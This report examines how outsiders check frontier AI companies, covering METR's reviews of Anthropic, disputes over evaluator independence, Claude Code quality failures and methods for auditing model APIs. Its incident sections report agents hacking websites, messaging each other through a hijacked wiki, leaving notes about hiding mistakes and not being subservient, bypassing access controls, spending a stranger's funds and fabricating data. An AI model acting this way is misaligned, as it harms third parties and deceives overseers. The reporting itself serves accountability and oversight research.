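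The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meant to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration study, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who has argued for publishing more of the evidence behind such judgements. Based on the acceleration study and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

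The 1.9 in METR's study and the number in Anthropic's August statement measure different things, so the 1.9 does not by itself show that the statement was wrong. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in 2024 and 2025, whatever the cause. If AI was responsible for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have run at about 1.18 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. If the true acceleration was 3, at the top of what METR considered unsurprising, the same calculation gives about 2.1. The calculation probably understates the effect of AI, which was already helping somewhat in 2024. So the August statement could have been right, and so could METR's view that a factor of 2 was plausible.

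In early November, Anthropic warned in an amendment to its securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it stated in another amendment that it had done so. The threshold applies to acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

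Anthropic therefore reached the conclusion METR had thought plausible for July, but for reasons that did not require it to say its August report had been wrong. METR's review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been reconsidering anyway. Either way, Anthropic's shares were about to be sold to investors, who could sue more easily over a misleading prospectus than over a misleading risk report.

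### What the access added, and what readers must take on trust

METR's access to Anthropic's internal models changed the estimated acceleration only slightly, but it let METR rule out an explanation that nobody outside could have excluded. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent system card, to about 1.9.

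METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies that hosted it, including the miscounted survey answer and the gap between the two August reports. This is the best evidence that it doesn't simply endorse what companies tell it. But METR is only one reviewer, and no second team has had the same data. Another team might have reached a figure other than 1.9, as METR itself did when it changed its assumptions.

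The company also controls what the reviewer looks at. Halfway through the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. The check would have helped show how much of Anthropic's research budget goes to safety, which its accounts don't reveal. Bot Mutiny's summary gives no reason for the decision, which might have been entirely practical, but METR had no power to insist on the check.

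METR also cannot always confirm that a company has fixed the problems it finds. Earlier in the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but that METR has not verified this.

Few people can do this work, and the companies want to hire them. One member of the Anthropic team had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR sensibly disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The need to keep access to companies creates a more general pressure that is harder to remove. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

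These reviews assume that the company is cooperating honestly. METR acknowledged after an earlier pilot with Anthropic that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer can spot a weak argument, a miscount or a misleading summary in the documents a company hands over, but may have no way of knowing about a document the company withheld.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

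In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning to let evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its main sources, two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that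 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed secret details and let reviewers disclose when the cuts were large. Terms clearly vary between contracts. Stan describes one, seen by Reuters, under which evaluators could apparently publish even confidential details without the company's consent.

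OpenAI's reply is consistent with its promise if editorial independence means freedom to reach and publish any conclusion. Anthropic's approval right over new firms, even if temporary, is much harder to reconcile with "without editorial control". New evaluators are also the ones the public has least reason to assume are independent.

Freedom to publish conclusions is less useful without freedom to publish the evidence for them. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as vital intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving are central to the question in METR's acceleration study, published three weeks later, but they would also be useful to a competitor.

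Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. METR can therefore publish a damning conclusion, but it might have to leave out facts that would persuade a sceptic.

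#### How real the danger of leaks is

The companies have reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation that holds confidential material from several frontier developers is an obvious target, and it has far less money to defend itself than those developers do.

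Reuters reported two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company might have to stay away from other companies during that time. Observers could discourage leaks, but staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room. METR published its investigation of OpenAI's agents two weeks after starting work at Anthropic, using a small team for each. The second precaution would have little effect on this arrangement if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could force METR to choose between companies, and few other organisations could replace it.

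#### Who counts as independent

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence. It takes independence to mean holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, since it took no fee for the acceleration study. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because it relies on companies for tokens and access, and now on Anthropic for office space.

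Other evaluators are in a weaker position. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said that evaluation should not work this way. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, so payment need not make a review worthless, but they work to common standards and under regulators, and AI evaluators mostly do not. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked.

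Some outsiders responded to the offers of access with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raised doubts about the state of the science of evaluation and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's work, so readers would have to take less on trust.

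### Government testers

A government can pay its own testers, so they don't need a company's fees or free tokens. The best-documented example is Britain's AI Security Institute. A Foreign Office minister said in a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute had strong relationships with frontier developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to ...".

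However, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. This is compatible with the minister's answer if the institute tests most leading models and companies sometimes decline. But the minister named no models and did not say how long the institute had each one, what it could see, or whether it found anything that delayed a release. A buyer therefore cannot learn from the answer whether government testers examined a particular model before it went on sale.

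## Failures reported by companies, users and staff

Outside reviewers see a company for a few weeks, but customers use its products every day and are often the first to notice problems. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become careless and forgetful. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives then pointed to two changes they had made to speed up the tool and save tokens, both listed in a public log. On 23 April the company published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate mistakes.

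### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is a model plus a layer of ordinary software that assembles each request, carries out the model's commands and shows the results. All three faults were in that layer, so the model's weights did not change.

The first was a deliberate choice. When Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, its default effort level was "high", and it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". Its own tests had found medium effort slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic knew about the loss of quality but misjudged how much users would mind. It announced the change in an in-product message and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and now calls the change the wrong trade-off.

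In the same post, Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models. The effort change gave subscribers less reasoning for the same fee, which is consistent with that statement only if "models" means the weights and not the product customers use.

The second fault was a bug. A model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends it the whole conversation each time, including its earlier reasoning. Anthropic reduces the processing this requires by caching, or temporarily storing, text the model has already processed. If a user leaves a session idle for long enough, the stored copy expires and the model has to process everything again at the next request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a conversation has 900,000 tokens and that one request would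 use up a large part of a subscriber's allowance.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If Claude had worked out that it must not rename a function because another program relied on it, it might rename the function a few steps later because that reasoning had been deleted. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

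The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employees' own use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

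Anthropic describes these idle sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026), in a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes having 11 of them open at once and probably spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. In its tests, Anthropic evidently assumed a way of working that differs from that of at least some heavy users.

The third fault was a line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt when it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the model was wordy, the line limited it to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the line on 20 April. A narrow set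 of tests can miss a drop this small, and an individual user would find it almost impossible to tell from bad luck.

The three faults affected different users at different times, so complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual ones. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, test every system prompt change more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. On 23 April it also reset usage limits for all subscribers, though this did little for people who had already cancelled.

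#### What the explanation left open

Anthropic said that its API was unaffected. Customers could test their own API requests, but only the company had the records to confirm this for everybody. But the faults did affect the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents with the same software as Claude Code, so some businesses may have passed the problem on to their own customers.

At least one possible cause that is not among the three came up in a discussion with users on the forum Hacker News. Cherny, posting as bcherny, had read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. Every request had asked for high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested switching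 it off while the team investigated. One user replied that this helped enormously, and another that the results were just as poor. Anthropic did not mention the feature in its explanation of 23 April.

InfoQ also reports that some users found Claude Code sending tasks to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. It says another user reported that the instruction to be brief was still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it.

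Many customers suspected that Anthropic's real aim was to save computing power. It had a motive, since it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Lower effort saves computing power, but the memory bug probably wasted it by causing cache misses. The shortage may explain why Anthropic was looking for efficiencies, but it does not explain the bug well.

### Stella Laurenzo's analysis

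The most detailed evidence from users came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked Laurenzo to a complaint on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. benvanik (2026) also posted the analysis behind the complaint, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a command) between 30 January and 1 April. A closing note credits somebody called Ben with building the analysis tools, so the sessions were probably not Laurenzo's own.

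The main comparison is between two weeks of good performance and a period after the complaints began.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are useful because they record what Claude did rather than anyone's opinion of the code. A model, like a programmer, is likely to break something if it edits a file without reading it.

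The analysis also estimates how much Claude was reasoning. Anthropic began hiding the text of the reasoning in these logs on 5 March and hid all of it from 12 March, but each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string of characters that stayed visible. In 7,146 blocks where both the text and the signature were available, the signature closely predicted the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97). By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

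InfoQ concludes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match only partly. Most of the estimated fall in reasoning happened before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, and reasoning did not fall further after that. The data include only the first week of the memory bug and end before Anthropic added the instruction to be brief. Something else probably changed in February, when Opus 4.6 arrived. Users may have been seeing the new model's habits, or the adaptive thinking that Cherny was investigating.

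The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and more than ten in March, across ten projects. Based on the percentages in the table, there were about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one. Harder tasks or less supervision could therefore explain part of the decline. Most of the January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them.

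Some of the most striking numbers are weak evidence. A script that detected Claude giving up early or avoiding blame went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. Its author had added each phrase to it after a particular incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not yet exist. Estimated reasoning was shortest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, which the analysis cites as evidence that Anthropic was rationing it when demand was high. But reasoning was also shorter across evenings and nights as a whole than during working hours, and the figure for 1 a.m. comes from only 13 blocks. Claude Opus 4.6, the model accused of not checking its work, also wrote the analysis and was responsible for checking the evidence.

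Even with these limits, the logs are good evidence that one heavy user's experience became much worse. They cannot establish why, as the user recognised. The analysis includes a request for Anthropic to report how many reasoning tokens each answer used, even if it keeps the reasoning hidden.

The user paid $400 in subscription fees in March for work that the analysis prices at $42,121. That calculation uses $75 per million output tokens, three times what Anthropic was charging for its latest Opus models, so a more realistic figure is about $14,000, or 35 times the subscription fee. A company that loses so much on its heaviest subscribers has an obvious incentive to make its model reason less for them, as the theory of flat fees predicts.

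Other outside measurements are harder to interpret. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. The gap between the companies is large, but the one-point difference between the two Claude models is not evidence of a decline.

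### Two earlier quality failures

Something similar had happened at Anthropic in 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three bugs in the computers that run its models.

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
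- **Stray characters.** From 25 August a faulty setting occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious mistakes in code.
- **Missing words.** A model picks each token from a list of likely candidates. A hidden fault in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips sometimes dropped the likeliest candidate from the list.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of requests affected could be much smaller, because people send many of them. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one failure. The failures were not independent, however, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. As a result, a few people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

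The risk also depended on where the customer had bought the service. The error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% through Google's, a difference that customers choosing between the two in August could not have known about.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most conversations that went wrong. Afterwards, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service. Seven months later, its tests failed to detect two faults in the software around the model, though the promised checks may well have helped with faulty servers.

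In OpenAI's best-known quality failure, by contrast, some staff had noticed the problem before release. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so these ratings weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

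Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on formal tests, though none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April. By that Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It published the full explanation on 2 May.

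The users who liked the update were judging a credence good. Someone asking whether to quit their job may enjoy hearing that it is a brilliant idea and not find out for years that it was a bad one, so user satisfaction is poor evidence of the quality of such advice. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small changes and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

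### Agents that broke into other people's systems

A sycophantic model mainly harms its users, but the safety failures of 2026 often harmed people who had no dealings with the company.

In July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, by its own account the day after it happened. It was much slower to disclose a related case. From mid-May, its agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language website about programming, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to leave messages for one another. Outside researchers documented this and Reuters reported it in early September. OpenAI confirmed it only then, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

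Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it stayed quiet because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach, for which it had an established procedure, and the wiki as another example of misalignment, meaning that a model pursued aims its developer did not intend. This distinction made little sense for the wiki, whose owners had the same cleanup to do either way, though it may be a sensible way to organise research. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case did not fit neatly into Europe's reporting categories either.

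Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that Vanderbilt University's public web statistics showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, the agents wrote their searches, and one person's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

#### OpenAI's published cases

On 17 September OpenAI launched a page for reporting misalignment, which opened with six cases. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, called it an important step towards transparency. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out.

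A model in training left notes telling its future self that it had no obligation to be subservient. This happened 27 times, which Williams described as relatively infrequent. Another model left notes about hiding its mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked". A third used login details without permission to look for earnings figures for a California county, and made the figures up when it still could not find them. A fourth created a web page because it needed one to cite.

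By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions, all from June. One model got round the access controls on a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. An AI grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. If OpenAI had trained on those scores, it could have taught the model to get round access controls. Another model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a test, after its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

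OpenAI did not know about three of these four cases until August or September. Poor monitoring, rather than secrecy, caused most of the delay in those three. This is arguably more worrying, since a company can't report or stop behaviour it hasn't noticed. The wiki was also a failure of disclosure, because staff knew about it. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all training and testing activity. The page already included a case from 6 October, at most ten days old, which is some sign that delays are getting shorter.

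Delays in reporting a breach matter most to its victims. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because little harm seems to have followed, but the people responsible for the portal did not know to check for harm for about three months.

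#### Anthropic's intrusions during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

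Although the models had believed what Anthropic told them, it judged their behaviour misaligned because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate case that British government testers reported. The finding about concealment depends on Anthropic's own reading of its records, but a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have blamed the configuration error alone.

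First accounts of such incidents have been incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later acknowledged their agents had gone further than they first reported. Both blamed small operational mistakes that left agents online, and tasks so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts the incidents with the companies' statements to the US Senate in 2023, when Sam Altman said OpenAI built safety into its systems "at all levels". The incidents show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate by 2026, though they don't prove that Altman was insincere.

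### A gap in Anthropic's safety filters

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company's safety classifiers had a gap for eleven months, about ten times as long as Claude Code's lower effort setting lasted.

Customers complain almost immediately when a classifier blocks harmless questions, but most notice nothing when it blocks too little, and anyone who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet. Ratings of published documents wouldn't reveal such a gap either, so the public learned of this one only because Anthropic chose to report it.

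The gap does not show that anybody used Claude to cause serious harm during those months. Finding out would require searching the affected conversations for dangerous requests, which only Anthropic can do. An outside auditor could help by checking how thorough the search was and by sending harmless test requests that the classifier should catch. If an auditor had sent such requests to the affected part of the service once a month, the gap might have lasted weeks instead of months.

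### Staff who resigned

Employees can see much of what the public can't. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported his resignation and also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

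Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not the company's reply, but Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee when a senior colleague who stayed also thinks the danger is very serious. They could still disagree about whether Anthropic is reducing or increasing the danger, and an outsider cannot settle that from a resignation statement.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". His role had made him unusually well placed to know how OpenAI turns test results into public claims. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

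The criticism and the reply are about equally hard to check. "Broken" is a judgement about a whole company, and OpenAI says it slows down when necessary but decides for itself what is necessary. OpenAI could support its reply much better by naming releases it had delayed, with dates and reasons. Examples of findings that managers had ignored or softened would strengthen Robinson's case, though a former employee might have to reveal confidential information to describe them.

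The employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki did not give their names, but their testimony is stronger in that they described a particular event, outsiders could look at the edits, and OpenAI then confirmed its role.

Satisfied employees have less reason to resign or speak publicly, so the people who resign are not a random sample of staff. But employees who stay often own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. A confidential survey of all safety staff, run by somebody outside the company, would reduce both problems.

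### Who noticed, and how long the public waited

The table compares nine of these failures. The days run from the start of the fault to a public explanation, except in the Medicare case, where they run until the government received notice.

| Failure | Who apparently noticed first | Days to explanation | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower effort | Anthropic, in its own tests | 0 for the change, 50 for the full account | The setting, and answers at each level |
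| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Users | 28 | Forgetful behaviour, and perhaps the instructions their own computer sent |
| Claude Code, brevity instruction | Anthropic, after complaints | 7 | The wording of the instruction |
| Anthropic's 2025 server bugs | Users | At least 42 | Strange answers, but not which server produced them |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | OpenAI's testers | 8 | The model's tone, but not how OpenAI trained it |
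| German wiki | OpenAI staff or outside researchers | About 115 | The edits, which were public |
| Cryptocurrency payment | OpenAI, in September | About 110 | Very little without knowing which wallet |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | About 90 | The portal's own records, for the government |
| Anthropic's classifier gap | Anthropic | More than 330 | Almost nothing |

The quality failures took one to seven weeks to explain, while the safety failures took three months or more. The sample is small and includes only failures that became public, so the pattern may not hold in general. There is good reason to expect it, though, because customers who get bad code complain, compare notes and threaten to leave, whereas the owners of a hacked website may not know it was hacked.

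The delay also depends on the companies' monitoring. It would be between two and seven weeks if measured from when OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency payment. That would be a fairer measure of the company's candour, but it would leave out the two months or more before anyone there noticed the payment.

Outsiders could check more in Claude Code than in the other products because part of it runs on the customer's own computer. A skilled programmer can intercept the requests it sends and read the system prompt, which is presumably how one user found that the instruction to be brief was still there. Anthropic's account implies that the instruction to discard old reasoning was also in those requests, so someone who knew what to look for might have found the bug before Anthropic did. Faults on a company's servers don't show up in the requests, so outsiders have to infer them from the answers.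 Researchers have studied this kind of inference in a separate line of experiments.

### Why these failures cannot be counted

Ranking companies by the number of incidents on record could be misleading. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR searched public documents for individual cases of agents misbehaving and found 24 with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in detail, so the counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models, or that Google's models never do.

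Suppose one company's agents cause 40 serious incidents in a year. The company detects half of them and publishes all it detects, so the public hears of 20. Another company's agents cause 200, but it detects only a tenth and publishes half of those, so the public hears of ten. The second company looks safer, even though its agents cause five times as many serious incidents. If customers and journalists punish companies for each incident they publish, the first company would also be better off if it stopped looking for incidents.

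Even a complete list would not give a failure rate. OpenAI's 27 notes about subservience would be alarming if they came from 100 training runs, but much less so if they came from ten million. It also matters how many of those runs gave the model a chance to leave notes.

Outsiders who found incidents independently could roughly estimate how many a company has not published. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch have marks. Suppose outside researchers found ten incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and four were among the 19 on its page. That would suggest OpenAI publishes about 40% of its incidents and that the true total is about 48. But the method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. Researchers are far more likely to come across edits to a public website than an agent misusing a private internal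 system, and companies may be more willing to publish cases that outsiders would discover anyway. Both lists would then miss the same hidden cases, and the estimate would be too low.

Companies that took part in METR's spring risk assessment shared two more of the incidents in its collection on condition of anonymity. This is direct evidence that companies know of cases they have not publicly linked to themselves.

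## Experiments in checking models and bills from outside

Researchers have tested how much outsiders can infer from a service's answers and bills, mostly using open-weight models, which they could also run themselves.

### Which model answered?

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and one odd answer proves little. But each model has its own set of probabilities for the answers it might give. An auditor can collect many answers from both a service and a trusted copy of the advertised model, then test whether the two sets could have come from the same probabilities.

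The false alarm rate of such a test is how often it flags an honest service, and the detection rate is how often it flags a dishonest one. Auditors usually set the false alarm rate at 5%. If the detection rate is also 5%, the test is useless, because it flags honest and dishonest services equally often.

Providers can save money by compressing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Each weight usually takes 16 bits, so an 8-bit version needs half the memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the obvious ways of detecting this mostly fail:

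- **Asking the model.** Models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave technical details such as their size correctly less than 5% of the time.
- **Comparing test scores.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the real model.
- **Training software to recognise the writing.** After studying 10,000 answers from each version, the software told full and compressed models apart about half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same approach can distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time.

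Turning off the randomness didn't help either. The same model should then give identical answers, but across 100 questions the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy. This is probably because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects every token after it.

#### The rank-based uniformity test

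Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a more sensitive method. It has five steps:

1. The auditor takes 100 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT, sends each to the service once, and sends each to the trusted copy 100 times. Every answer stops after 30 tokens.
2. The auditor uses the trusted copy to score all the answers. At each point in an answer, the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer made entirely of the copy's first choices scores 0, and surprising words raise the score.
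3. For each question, the auditor finds where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores. If 37 of them are lower, the result is 0.37. The auditor breaks ties at random.
4. If the service runs the advertised model, the 100 results should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth of the range. A substitute that tends to choose words the copy finds less likely would produce too many results near 1.
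5. A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how uneven the results are. The auditor concludes that the models differ if chance alone would produce such an uneven spread less than 5% of the time.

The audit needs only 3,000 tokens from the service, which would cost 7.5 cents at $25 per million, plus the price of sending the questions. It needs 300,000 from the trusted copy, but a single graphics chip was enough for the small models in this study. The questions look like normal traffic and each appears only once, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the audit and switch to the real model during it.

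Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model, from 0% to 100%, and averaged the detection rate across that range. For 4-bit versions the average was 64% for Llama 3.2 3B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma 2 9B. Detection should be better when a provider swaps every answer, because the averages include cases in which it swaps few or none. For 8-bit versions the averages were 13%, 5% and 5%, so for Mistral and Gemma the test detected substitutes no more often than it raised false alarms.

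Larger changes were easier to find. When the researchers added a hidden system prompt telling a model to ignore its safety rules, the average detection rate was between 86% and 90%. Compression that barely changes the answers also does less damage to quality, but the customer still pays full price for a model that is cheaper to run.

#### Live services and mixed serving

The researchers also tried the method on live services that host open-weight models. Llama 3.2 3B from two hosting companies, Nebius and Novita, differed from the trusted copy in at least 96% of trials. That is strong evidence of a difference, but different software or settings could cause it as easily as compression.

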